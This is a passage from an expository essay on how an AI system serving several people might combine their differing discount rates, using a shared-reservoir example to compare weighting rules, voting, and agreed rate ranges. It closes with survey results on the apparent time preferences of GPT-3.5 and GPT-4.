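The weaker principle matters more when people can divide the benefits. Suppose Karl gives Ines later income in exchange for earlier income. Each gains at their own discount rate, but Karl loses at hers, so the group may refuse the trade. Refusing would protect Karl if he seemed impatient only because he was short of cash, but it would lose both of them the gains from trade if they really do value time differently.

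A designer could also drop the requirement that the rule work for any combination of discount rates. Pitis observes that if there were an objectively correct time preference, the system could apply it to everybody and the impossibility would go away. For effects on other people, there is a strong case for a δ of zero or close to it, which removes much of the problem. For effects on the principals' own lives, imposing a rate would be paternalistic. Correcting errors in the measured rates is easier to justify, but it solves the problem only if all the corrected rates are the same.

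Relaxing the axioms about uncertainty achieves nothing, because Jackson and Yariv's theorem holds even when every outcome is certain.

That leaves stationarity, which is the easiest requirement to give up. It has little appeal as a standard of rationality, and fewer than 2% of the people who chose for others in Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment satisfied it. But a group that gives up stationarity must also give up at least one of time consistency and time invariance, because together those two imply stationarity. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is a combination of stationarity and time invariance. A group can stick to its plans and still take account of everyone if it gives up time invariance.

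To do so, the system must shrink each person's weight over time at that person's own discount rate. In year 50 Ines would then have 88% of the total weight and Karl 12%, and the group would go ahead with the project it approved at the start. In the hotel example, Alice's weight would be four times Bob's after two years, and the agent would expand on schedule. Pitis reaches the same solution in a different way.

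Millner and Heal defend shrinking weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner with time-invariant preferences would take some of Bertha's savings to make the twins' shares equal again, which most people would consider unfair. That judgment makes sense if past enjoyment still counts. A planner who adds up each twin's wellbeing since the inheritance, using fixed weights, will rank future plans exactly as a planner with shrinking weights does.

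This defence is less convincing when everyone shares the same outcome. Ada had more than Bertha in the early years, but Karl gets no more from the reservoir than Ines does. He gets only a plan that favours early benefits more than she would like. In return, he has almost no say over the reservoir in year 100, even though he still lives beside it.

Hayashi and Lombardi add that a group can achieve time consistency trivially by picking any ranking on the first day and sticking to it, however bad the ranking is. They also doubt that a planner could keep such a commitment in the extreme case where one of two people cares only about today. An efficient division of resources would leave that person with nothing from tomorrow onwards, and a decent planner would be tempted to intervene.

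Giving up time invariance also makes the starting date matter. Suppose two towns have identical residents and reservoirs, but one began its plan in 1976 and the other in 2026. The town with the 1976 plan would accept a return of 2% over the coming year, while the town with the 2026 plan would refuse it. Keeping a promise also means treating people differently because of something that happened in the past, so this difference may be less arbitrary than it looks.

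The argument for keeping the original weights depends on the same people staying involved. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract and weighs its own members' views afresh, so time invariance describes what happens more realistically. Millner and Heal do not claim that it is fairer, and much of the oil may be gone by the time later generations decide.

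The most reasonable choice for a system with fixed principals is therefore to give up stationarity and time invariance, and to keep time consistency and the Pareto principle. Before they agree, the principals should know that the influence of the impatient ones will fade. New principals have their own claim to be heard, so the system should revise the weights when they join, even if that means abandoning some plans. It should not reset the weights just because it is rerunning the calculation.

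## Rules that combine differing rates

No rule for combining discount rates can meet all the usual requirements, so every proposal drops one. Proposals that drop different requirements also differ in whose preferences prevail.

### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis gives up the assumption that only the agent's current state matters. In Pitis's main example, the two principals are parts of one person, a wish to play and a wish to work. In each period the agent does one or the other. Playing is worth 0.5 units to the wish to play, which has a discount factor of 0.5 per period. Working is worth 0.3 units to the wish to work, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

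| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent adds up the two wishes with equal weights again in the next period, it faces the same table and plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst of the four plans.

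To fix this, Pitis multiplies each wish's weight by that wish's discount factor after every step. After one period of play, the wish to play has a weight of 0.5 and the wish to work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. Starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Pitis proves that the same method works for any number of principals. If the weights can depend on the past in this way, the group's preferences meet all the requirements at once, which is impossible with fixed weights. The agent needs to store only one running number per principal, not its whole history. If the discount factors never change, it needs to track only the number of steps elapsed, since a principal's weight after t steps is their starting weight multiplied by their discount factor t times.

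### Who decides in the long run

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent keeps following a plan that was best by the first period's standards. Pitis cites a 1978 result by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page showing that, under some mild assumptions, this kind of consistency requirement makes the first period's preferences decisive for all time. If the people who made the plan die before it ends, their descendants still have to carry it out.

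The most patient principal also comes to decide everything. In the example, the ratio of the weight on work to the weight on play is multiplied by 1.8 each period, so after ten periods it is 357 times as large. For Ines and Karl the change is slower. Bahmani and colleagues use a method to find when an agent should stop departing from the most patient principal's wishes. Applied here, it shows that if Karl gains K times as much from an action as Ines loses, the system will stop taking that action after (ln K)/0.04 years, which is 58 years for K = 10 and 115 years for K = 100.

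Pitis thinks that treating each period as a separate generation and adding up all their valuations is hardly an improvement on the first period's dictatorship. If the future is endless, the weights have to shrink for the total to stay finite, so a limited number of early generations decide nearly everything. Another approach looks for the unchanging policy that does best on average over all periods, which in the example is always to work. But one period of play at the start would raise the first period's total from 3.00 to 3.20 and leave every later period as well off as before.

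### Loosening the first period's hold

Pitis's two compromises give up a little consistency so that later preferences count. The simpler one, N-step commitment, lets a plan run for N steps and then resets all the weights to their starting values. The first decision-maker loses little from the reset, because discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless when valued from the first period. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 periods, its total is already 3.09, so whatever it does after that, it gets more than it would from always working.

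In the example, an agent with regular resets plays once every N periods. This is worth 2.78 by first-period standards if N is 5, 3.04 if N is 10 and 3.19 if N is 30. Resetting too often is therefore worse than never playing. Resets also make influence jump on particular dates. If Ines and Karl reset their weights every ten years, Karl's share falls from 50% to 40% over the decade and then returns to 50% overnight, which gives him a reason to postpone a contested decision until the day after the reset.

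Historical discounting avoids the jumps by letting the influence of past preferences fade. At each step, a principal's new weight is

h × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − h) × fresh weight.

Here γᵢ is the principal's discount factor, γ is a factor for the group, and the fresh weight is the weight the principal would get if the group started again today. The number h, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. (Pitis writes it as η, but it is unrelated to the η in the Ramsey equation.) If h is 1, this is the original rule with permanent commitment, and if h is 0, the system ignores the past.

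Pitis tests the rule on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten periods, the agent's wish to play gradually gives way to a wish to play occasionally. This second wish has a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent can satisfy it only by playing after a long enough break. The last column of the table shows the value of each result under the agent's first-period preferences.

| h | What the agent does | Value |
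|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 periods, then every 10 periods | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | The same | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 periods, then every 10 periods | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

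With h at 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, and the agent eventually adopts the pattern that later decision-makers want. But the new preferences are fully in place by the tenth period, and the agent keeps working for another 40 periods. With h at 0.90, the agent changes much sooner, and the first decision-maker still gets 97% of the best possible value. The lower setting seems fairer to later decision-makers unless the first ones gave up a lot for their plan.

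If h is 0.98 per year and γ is Ines's discount factor, Karl's influence would fall from a half to about a quarter and stay there instead of disappearing. The choice of γ affects the system's choices under historical discounting because the rule mixes rescaled old weights with fresh ones. Under the original rule, γ has no effect on them because it rescales everyone's weight equally. If γ is Karl's discount factor, he ends up with no influence. If the system instead rescales the weights to add up to one every year, he keeps about a fifth.

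Pitis mentions the first two of these methods as possibilities, but leaves the choice of γ open and calls it a normative question. Pitis warns researchers not to accept an answer just because it seems to work. The example of Ines and Karl shows why, since a setting that looks like a technical detail can determine whether a principal keeps any say.

There may be other ways to share influence over time. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that designers could learn from how people already do this, such as by taking turns and queuing, but does not settle on a scheme.

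### Counting the preferences of later generations

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep a fixed discount rate and weaken the Pareto principle. The usual principle requires a planner to follow any preference that everyone alive today shares. Their version, intergenerational Pareto, requires this only if everyone in every present and future generation shares the preference. If the whole present generation wants to ruin a forest for its own benefit, the planner may refuse. In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about what later generations consume, and passes on their tastes and patience to a child. The planner must give every person in every generation some weight.

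Counting later people makes a fixed rate possible because they treat their own time as the present. Suppose everyone is like Karl, and the planner wants a rate of 3%, or a discount factor of 0.970 for next year. Today's people give next year a weight of only 0.951. The planner can add the missing 0.019 by giving next year's people that weight, and can do the same for each later year with slightly smaller weights. Adding later people can only increase the weight on later dates, so this method can produce a discount rate below a person's own but never above it.

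The range of rates it allows depends on whether people enjoy the same things. If Ines and Karl have the same tastes and the future is finite, the planner can use any rate below Karl's 5%, the higher of their two rates. If their tastes differ, the rate must be below Ines's 1%. Suppose Ines cares only about fishing in the reservoir and Karl only about irrigation. A planner with one fixed rate must discount fishing at that rate, but only Ines and her descendants care about fishing. Counting her descendants can only lower her 1% rate, so the planner's rate must be below 1%.

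Most real groups are somewhere in between. In a group of two anglers who discount at 1% and 4% and two farmers who discount at 2% and 5%, the least patient angler's rate is 4% and the least patient farmer's is 5%. The planner's rate must be below the lower of these, 4%. With an endless future, the rate must be below that of the most patient person even if everyone has the same tastes. At any higher rate, that person would eventually give distant dates more weight than the group does, however little influence the person had.

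For someone with quasi-hyperbolic preferences, these limits depend only on the long-run discount factor d, so present bias (β) does not affect them. A planner could therefore use the rule without first deciding whether to correct people's present bias.

Feng and Ke conclude that a rate near zero, like Stern's, is justifiable. Their theorem supports that conclusion only if someone in the group has a rate near zero, but in a large population somebody almost certainly does. The rule's main weakness is that one very patient resident can set the limit for a whole town, and surveys measure time preference too poorly to identify that resident with certainty. Feng and Ke also show that the limit is fragile, since a very small difference in tastes can move it from the least patient person's rate to the most patient person's, which for Ines and Karl means from 5% to 1%.

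The rule also guarantees later people less than it seems to. In the example where everyone is like Karl, the people alive today have 61% of the total weight of all generations, even if the future never ends. But each generation gets the same large share when its turn comes, so the first has no permanent dictatorship.

A low discount rate can also affect how a planner should treat people alive now. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, argues that, under standard assumptions, a planner who cares more about the future must care less about the elderly. Suppose savings earn 3% a year, so a 30-year-old can turn one unit of goods today into 2.46 units at age 60. If the planner discounts goods at only 1%, those 2.46 units are worth as much as 1.82 units given to a 60-year-old now. A planner who respects the young person's choices about saving must therefore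 value a unit for a 30-year-old today 1.82 times as highly as a unit for a 60-year-old.

*When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (Buhai, 2026) shows that this conclusion may not hold when young and old people also differ in wealth, earnings or access to credit. In a model economy, each comparison between closely matched people favoured the younger one, but the overall ranking could favour either age group, depending on how the comparisons were combined. A low discount rate therefore does not prove that a system neglects old people, but its designers should check whether it does.

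### Adopting one member's rate

Under Hayashi and Lombardi's weaker Pareto principle, which counts only gains that hold at every member's discount rate, the group must still adopt one member's rate. Suppose the rule also must not depend on people's names, and a tiny change in their preferences must not make the group's rate jump. The only rules left rank the members' rates and always pick the same position, such as the lowest, the highest or the median. Under these rules, the group's tastes are a simple average of its members' tastes.

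With only two people there is no middle position, so the group has to use either Ines's rate or Karl's. In a town of thousands, the median is a natural and stable choice. If a shortage of cash makes one resident's 5% rate look like 50%, the median moves little or not at all. But in a town where 51 people discount at 5% and 49 at 1%, the 49 have no influence on how the town treats the future, even if they have much more at stake.

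Economists first proposed this kind of weakened Pareto principle for groups whose members hold different beliefs. Critics can object that if beliefs differ, someone must be mistaken, whereas a discount rate is a matter of taste. Hayashi and Lombardi reply that standard theory also infers beliefs from choices and cannot show that those beliefs are wrong, and that education shapes beliefs as well as patience. Their reply is a fair reason to question people's discount rates, but a weaker reason to replace everyone's rate with one neighbour's.

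A more cautious rule judges each plan at whichever member's discount rate gives it the lowest value. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique studied several ways of combining discount rates, and *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes one of them as selecting the most pessimistic discount function. Under this rule, the group would value a benefit of 1,000 units in a century at 6.7 units today, using Karl's rate, but would count a harm of the same size as 368 units, using Ines's. The rule protects people from later harms but gives the group little reason to invest in later benefits.

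### Averaging dates

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) keep both stationarity and the Pareto principle but give up expected utility, the assumption that the value of an uncertain prospect is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. Their rule applies to a single benefit, such as the completion of a research project, whose arrival date may be uncertain.

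The rule averages how long people are willing to wait. Ines would accept a delay of 69 years in return for doubling a benefit, and Karl would accept 14 years. If they have equal weights, the group accepts the average, 42 years, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1.67%. In general, for two people with equal weights,

1/r = ½(1/r₁ + 1/r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are their rates and r is the group's.

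If the date of a benefit is uncertain, each person first names a fixed date that they would like equally well. Suppose a benefit is equally likely to arrive in 20 or 100 years. Ines likes this as much as a fixed wait of 52.2 years, while Karl, who cares mostly about the chance of an early benefit, likes it as much as a fixed wait of 33.5 years. The group uses the average, 42.85 years. Delaying everything by ten years would add ten years to both people's answers and so to the average, which is why the group's rankings are stationary.

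Mu and colleagues prove that every rule for such choices has this form if it satisfies stationarity, their version of the Pareto principle and some basic conditions. Only the weights can vary. With equal weights, the impatient person has more influence than one would expect from the rate of 1.67%, because Karl's view of an uncertain date counts as much as Ines's.

The rule keeps the group from reversing its choice merely because time passes, but because it gives up expected utility, the group can still reverse its choice when uncertainty is resolved. In the example, the group slightly prefers the uncertain date to a certain wait of 43 years. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, and heads would deliver the benefit at once under either plan. Before the toss, the group treats the uncertain plan as a wait of 16.6 years and the fixed-date plan as a wait of 15.4 years, so it chooses the fixed date.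 If the coin lands tails, the group faces the original choice and wants to switch to the uncertain date, even though it knew tails was possible.

A more serious problem is that the rule ranks only single benefits, each on one date. Mu and colleagues point out that when the date is certain, any fixed rate between the lowest and highest individual rates respects unanimous preferences. The impossibility theorems apply to plans with costs and benefits on several dates, which the rule does not rank.

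### One reservoir under every rule

The reservoir that Ines and Karl share can show how the rules differ in practice. Suppose they face three choices, with each benefit still worth the same to both of them:

- **The century:** release the water for 100 units now, or store it for 1,000 units in 100 years.
- **The later release:** take 100 units in year 50, or wait for 102 units in year 51. The system makes a plan today and can change it in year 50.
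- **The package:** accept or refuse the change from the previous section, which adds 100 units now, removes 1,000 in year 50 and adds 1,500 in year 100.

| Rule | The century | The later release: plan, then action | The package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shrinking weights | Store | Wait, wait | Accept |
| Weights reset every 10 years | Store | Wait, take 100 | Accept |
| Historical discounting, h = 0.98 | Store | Wait, take 100 | Accept |
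| Intergenerational Pareto, same tastes, at 3% | Release | Take 100, take 100 | Refuse |
| Intergenerational Pareto, any rate below 1% | Store | Wait, wait | Accept |
| One member's rate: Ines | Store | Wait, wait | Accept |
| One member's rate: Karl | Release | Take 100, take 100 | Accept |
| Most pessimistic rate | Release | Take 100, take 100 | Accept |
| Averaged dates | Store | Wait, wait | No ranking |

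Most of the rules favor storing the water for a century, but for different reasons. The 1,000 units are worth 187 today under permanent shrinking weights and 189 under averaged dates, so these two rules would almost always lead to the same choice here. Intergenerational Pareto does not settle the choice when people have the same tastes, because a planner may use 3% and release the water or use 2% and store it.

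The later release separates the rules that stick to their original plans from those that revise them as preferences change. Historical discounting switches away from waiting only by a narrow margin, because it values the 102 units at 99.9 when year 50 comes. With h at 0.99, it would wait. A designer can therefore use h to choose how large a gain the system will give up to keep to the original plan, which is harder to do with resets.

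By year 50 the early benefit is in the past, and the rest of the package is an immediate loss of 1,000 units followed by a gain of 1,500 another 50 years later. Ines would then value the rest at −90 units and Karl at −877, so both would oppose it. Intergenerational Pareto counts these later preferences, so a planner who uses 3% under it can refuse the package on behalf of the people of year 50, even though everyone alive today wants it.

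If those people are Ines and Karl themselves, refusing looks like paternalism, since they knew about the loss when they asked for the package and they got the early benefit in return. Permanent shrinking weights suit such a group better. If the people of year 50 are their grandchildren, who got none of the early benefit and never agreed to the loss, the planner has good reason to refuse. A town reservoir serves both kinds of people, and fewer of the original residents remain each year. Historical discounting fits that situation best, with fresh weights that include each newcomer and an h low enough that the original residents' plan loses influence about as fast as their number falls.

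## Votes, agreed ranges and leaving the choice to people

Historical discounting may suit a changing town, but somebody has to measure every resident's discount rate and choose a value for h. A vote avoids both tasks, because residents only have to say which option they prefer.

Suppose Lena, who discounts at 3% a year, joins Ines (1%) and Karl (5%). To her, 1,000 units in a century are worth about 50 today, so she and Karl vote to release the water for 100 units now, outvoting Ines. The result is the same if they vote on a discount rate and then apply it. If each voter wants a rate as close as possible to their own, the median rate, 3%, wins because Lena and Karl prefer it to any lower rate, and Lena and Ines prefer it to any higher one.

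A vote ignores how much each person has at stake. Storage would leave Ines 268 units better off, Karl 93 worse off and Lena 50 worse off. The later benefit is worth 141 units at the average of their three discount factors, so a system that used that average would store the water.

In return, a vote is harder to manipulate. If the town averaged the rates people reported, Karl could raise the average to 5%, the rate he wants, by claiming to discount at 11%, but the median would stay at 3%.

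Votes between two dated options are also more stable over time than decisions based on averaged discount factors. Suppose the choice is between 100 units in year 50 and 102 in year 51. Using the average of the three discount factors, waiting is narrowly better when the town plans today, but the 100 units are better when year 50 arrives. Lena and Karl prefer the 100 units on both occasions, so the majority's choice stays the same. This holds as long as the voters keep their constant rates and newcomers don't shift the median.

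### When the median rate does not win

The median no longer determines the result of a vote once proposals move benefits both earlier and later. The table adds a new version of the package from the last two sections, with more now and less in year 100. The last three columns give its present value to each voter.

| Proposal | Now | Year 50 | Year 100 | Ines | Lena | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
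| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original package | +100 | −1,000 | +1,500 | +45 | −48 | +28 |
| New package | +120 | −1,000 | +1,200 | −45 | −43 | +46 |

Ines and Karl vote for the original package over no change, although Lena, who has the median rate, opposes it. Lena and Karl prefer the new package to the original, but Ines and Lena prefer no change to the new package. Each option loses to one of the others, so the order of the votes decides the result. If the town votes first between the original package and no change, and then between the winner and the new package, it gets the new package. If it votes first between the new package and no change, and then between the winner and the original, it gets the original.

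Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles arise among three or more voters with the same tastes, unless a majority share one discount factor or the town limits what people may propose. The town can prevent cycles by allowing only proposals that differ by shifting benefits in one direction in time, as storing and releasing the water do.

### Committees that vote again and again

Another way to prevent cycles is to vote on one number at a time. *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) models a series of committees that manage a public asset with a fixed return, such as a sovereign wealth fund. Each committee decides only how much to spend at that moment, and knows that its successors will make their own decisions. Members disagree about the right δ for society but agree on how much extra consumption is worth, and the spread of opinion stays the same over time.

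If every committee votes, and its members correctly predict later votes, the result is the plan that the median member would have chosen alone. If each committee instead adds up its members' valuations with fixed weights, it wants later committees to be patient, but they will redo the sum from their own date and spend more than it wants. Saving therefore looks less worthwhile, so the committee spends more itself.

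When wellbeing is logarithmic, the committees that add up valuations behave like one person with a discount rate of

1 / Σ(yᵢ/δᵢ),

where δᵢ is a member's rate and yᵢ is that member's weight. Millner and Heal choose weights proportional to the members' rates, so that everyone has the same influence on the value of a plan that never changes. The formula then gives the ordinary mean, which a few very impatient members can raise a long way.

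Whatever the weights, a majority prefers the result of voting. Voting can even give a higher weighted sum, which is the measure the other committees use. In Drupp and colleagues' expert survey, 1,000 units of wellbeing in a century count as 589 today at the median δ and 317 at the mean. With the survey's spread of opinions and logarithmic wellbeing, voting gives the higher weighted sum at any return on the asset. If η is above 1, voting still does much better when the return is below about 2% a year, but adding up valuations does better at higher returns.

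These results depend on the committees being unable to bind their successors. Millner and Heal's earlier paper, *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, finds that when a group can commit itself, an efficient allocation always Pareto dominates voting, making someone better off and nobody worse off. An AI system could supply that commitment by reliably keeping to an agreed plan, which weakens the case for repeated votes where people can trust it to do so.

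### What people do when they choose for a group

A town could also appoint one person to decide for everyone. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people decide for others. In the working paper, 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices that determined payments to groups of three. The computer matched participants at random after each round, so each person's choice paid somebody else. Participants earned $39 on average, plus a $5 fee.

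Jackson and Yariv controlled how patient each group member was by assigning them an artificial discount factor, which reduced the cash value of tokens that stood for later periods. Nobody had to wait for money. In one pair of choices, the first member had a factor of 0.2 and the second a factor of 0.9, while the third got the same amount either way. The table gives the payments in experimental cents.

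| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens at once | 105 | 105 | 80 | **290** |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | **216** |

Someone who adds up the payments takes the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 in the second, although the second choice is just the first with a delay added. More than a third of participants chose this way. Over all such pairs, 75% of participants showed present bias and only one person was consistent. If everyone had chosen at random, the probability of so much present bias would have been about 10⁻²⁸.

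Just under a third of participants chose as if they cared only about the total. The others also disliked unequal payments, which helps explain why participants split over the delayed choice, where the larger total came with more inequality.

So a human planner can be inconsistent in the same way as an average of discount factors, even when every member of the group is consistent. But participants made separate choices in random order, and never had to keep or break a plan. A council that had promised to store water might well behave differently. The experiment also gives little evidence about how people treat real delays, since the only disadvantage of a later token was its lower exchange rate.

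### Acting only when every rate agrees

A group can avoid choosing a discount rate by acting only when the choice of rate wouldn't change the decision. In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique study a rule that ranks one plan above another only if the first plan's present value is at least as high at every rate in a given set.

Suppose the town accepts every discount rate from 1% to 5% as reasonable. It can spend 100 units on new pumps and gain 170 in year 10, or spend the same amount on planting trees and gain 200 in year 30. The table shows each project's present value after subtracting its cost.

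| Project | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pumps | +54 | +26 | +3 |
| Trees | +48 | −19 | −55 |

The pumps pass at every rate, so the town should buy them. The trees pass at 1% and fail at 3% and 5%, so the rule does not rank planting them above or below leaving the hillside bare.

When a project has one cost followed by one benefit, checking the lowest and highest rates is enough. More complicated plans need more checks. The original package, for example, passes at 1% and 5% but fails at 3%. If the set contains only Ines's and Karl's own rates, the rule accepts the package. If it also contains every rate in between, the rule gives no verdict, although both want the package.

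Where the rule gives no answer, the town will usually carry on as before, a bias towards the status quo that Chambers and Echenique acknowledge. Nobody plants the trees, and the reservoir gates stay as they were when the argument started, whether open or closed. People who want no change also have a reason to widen the set of rates. US guidance has recommended rates from 1% to 7% for effects on later generations, and if the town added 7% to its set, the case for the pumps would fail too.

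The rule works better as a filter. A system can use it to remove any plan that is worse than another at every rate, and leave people to argue about the rest. Chambers and Echenique suggest this as one of its uses.

For groups that need a complete ranking, the version that Chambers and Echenique published in 2018 includes a "multi-utilitarian" rule. It averages over discount rates with several different sets of weights and judges a plan by the lowest result. Suppose the town allows Ines any weight between 30% and 70% and gives Karl the rest. A benefit of 1,000 units in a century then counts as 115 units today, and a harm of the same size counts as 260. The rule is therefore less likely to reject long-term investments than one that always uses the most pessimistic individual rate, but someone has to choose the 30% and 70% limits.

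People can also look for a rate they would all accept. If Ines would accept any rate up to 2% and Karl any rate from 2% to 6%, they can agree on 2%. At that rate the trees are worth planting, because 200 units in year 30 count as 110 today. Most economists in the expert survey could accept 2%, so such agreements may often be possible. But the theorems still apply, because the original package has a value of −65 at 2%, and Ines and Karl would have to turn it down even though both want it at their own rates.

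### Whether respect for later people leads to agreement

All these procedures leave people's discount rates as they are. In *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism* (2016), Antony Millner argues that the rates themselves should move closer together if people respect the preferences of those who come later. He gives the example of a mother who cares about her children's wellbeing. Her children will care about their own children, so if she ignores that concern, she leaves out part of what matters to them. If she assumes they will be exactly as patient as she is, she imposes her preferences on them.

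Millner, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, works out what follows when there are two types of people. For Ines and Karl, the equations are

V_I = U + 0.990 × [w·V_I′ + (1 − w)·V_K′]

V_K = U + 0.951 × [(1 − w)·V_I′ + w·V_K′].

U is this year's benefit. V_I and V_K are Ines's and Karl's views of how well society is doing, and V_I′ and V_K′ are the views that people like them will hold next year. The number w is the weight that each gives to their own type.

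Next year's views mix views about the year after in the same way, so each extra year of delay mixes the two discount factors again. After enough years, both people's weights on later benefits fall at the same rate. If w is one-half, the shared factor is the average of 0.990 and 0.951, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 3%. The table shows how the answer depends on w.

| Weight on one's own type, w | Shared long-run rate | 1,000 units in 100 years, for Ines | The same, for Karl |
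|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 368 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 1.8% | 200 | 48 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 65 | 53 |
| 50% | 3.0% | 52 | 50 |

Giving even a little weight to the other type's view has a large effect, because the effect compounds over a hundred years. But agreement on the long-run rate does not guarantee agreement on a decision. With w at 99%, Ines would still store the water and Karl would still release it. With w at 90%, Ines would switch and both would release it. Millner proves that the shared rate approaches the lowest individual rate only when people give almost no weight to views other than their own.

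Millner also applied a more general model to survey answers from 173 economists. If each gave their own view 90% of the weight, the range of their recommended discount rates would shrink to less than an eighth of its width for delays beyond 50 years. The exercise assumes that the economists had not already allowed for other people's views in their answers. If some had, the model would adjust their answers for those views a second time.

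The agreement depends on the assumption that everyone gives some weight to every later type's own view of how well society is doing, including how much that type discounts the years after. A committed impartialist has good reason to reject this assumption. People in 2226 do not matter less because people in 2126 care little about them, and on Ramsey's view caring little about them is a mistake. A strict impartialist also does not fit the model, because it requires the total weight on all later years' wellbeing to be less than one.

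A present-centred person would reject the assumption for a different reason. They care only about people alive today, so they give no weight to the views of later people. Someone else may want later people to be well fed and healthy without wanting to adopt those people's opinions about their own descendants.

In the 2016 paper, Millner writes that anyone who departs from the agreed rate "would be guilty of paternalism". The charge is fair against a planner who overrides how people want to spread benefits over their own lives, but it is much weaker against the impartialist, who only refuses to let one generation's impatience reduce the weight given to another generation's welfare.

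*Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner 2020) reaches a similar result from a different assumption. Its planners are unsure of their present judgements and accept that they may change their minds, and all of them again agree on the long-run rate. Asking people to admit doubt is easier than asking them to defer to views they reject. But expecting to change one's mind is not always a reason to compromise now, because an impartialist who expects to grow more selfish with age can regard that change as a corruption to guard against.

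### Who may choose the procedure

The procedure can determine the result. Given a choice between 100 units now and 1,000 in a century, a majority vote among Ines, Lena and Karl leads to releasing the water, while averaging their discount factors leads to storing it. Requiring agreement at every rate from 1% to 5% gives no answer. Anyone who picks the procedure after seeing these results is in effect deciding what happens to the reservoir.

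The group could also vote on the procedure. Millner and Heal show that in their model a majority would always choose voting over adding up valuations. Majority support does not make voting fair to the minority, however. Millner and Heal quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that majority decision is not "a particularly just, or even plausible, way of judging alternatives" when the question is people's welfare.

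There is a good case for letting an AI system compute a compromise. A reservoir's gates need decisions every day, and no council can vote on all of them. Unlike a vote, a system can take account of how much each person gains or loses. It can also keep track of what it promised an outvoted or patient resident decades ago. If the town adopts a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour, the system also leaves less room to manipulate the outcome through the order of votes, as the two packages allow.

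But the compromise is only as good as the measured discount rates it uses, and somebody has to choose the rule and its weights. If engineers choose them, residents may never learn that anyone made a choice, and they cannot vote the engineers out.

Alternatively, the system can show what each rate implies and leave the decision to people who must answer for it. It can report the rates at which the decision changes without choosing a rate itself. The pumps are worthwhile at any rate below 5.3%, and the trees and storing the water for a century are each worthwhile at any rate below 2.3%. The original package is worthwhile below about 1.2% and above about 4.2%. A council that sees these figures can concentrate on the choices where its disagreement matters. Its members can also explain their reasons, and may discover that they disagree about growth or risk, which the system can help to investigate.

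The way the options are displayed can also influence the choice. A rate of 3% will look moderate in a list of 1%, 3% and 5%, but extreme in a list of 0%, 1% and 3%. A present value also does not show who gains and who loses. The council should therefore set the range of rates itself, and the system should report the effects on people at each date alongside the totals. Residents need to see the same display to judge how the council used it.

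Accountable people can decide badly, especially if they will have left office before the consequences appear. That is a reason to protect later generations by law, but only a weak one for letting an AI system decide, since its designers are even harder to remove.

How much the system should settle itself depends on the kind of decision. For frequent, reversible choices, such as this week's water release, it can apply a compromise that the council has adopted and regularly reviews. For a sea wall or a century of storage, there is a stronger case for showing people the consequences and letting them choose, because such decisions are rare and mistakes are hard to undo. The council should also agree beforehand on what the system will do if its members cannot reach a decision, because water will be either released or held back in the meantime.

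## What present AI models do with time preference

An AI system that carries out a town's agreed compromise, or lays out each option for the council, will probably contain a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Nobody writes a discount rate for money or wellbeing into such a model. Its training may use a discount factor γ, but γ weights steps of a training task, not years of anyone's life. Any time preference in the model's advice comes from its training as a whole, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers, much as they do with people.

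### Patient in one test, impatient in another

Early results showed extreme impatience. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one month to three years later. The extra tokens equaled annual interest of 5% to 200%. GPT-4 took the later payment 16% of the time. GPT-3.5 took it 22% of the time, but about as often at 5% interest as at 200%, so no discount rate describes its choices.

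GPT-4 responded to the interest offered, but its answers implied a discount rate above 100% a year in each of 22 languages. In English, with dollars in place of tokens, the rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in similar studies of people. Present bias cannot explain these high rates, because even the earlier payment was a month away.

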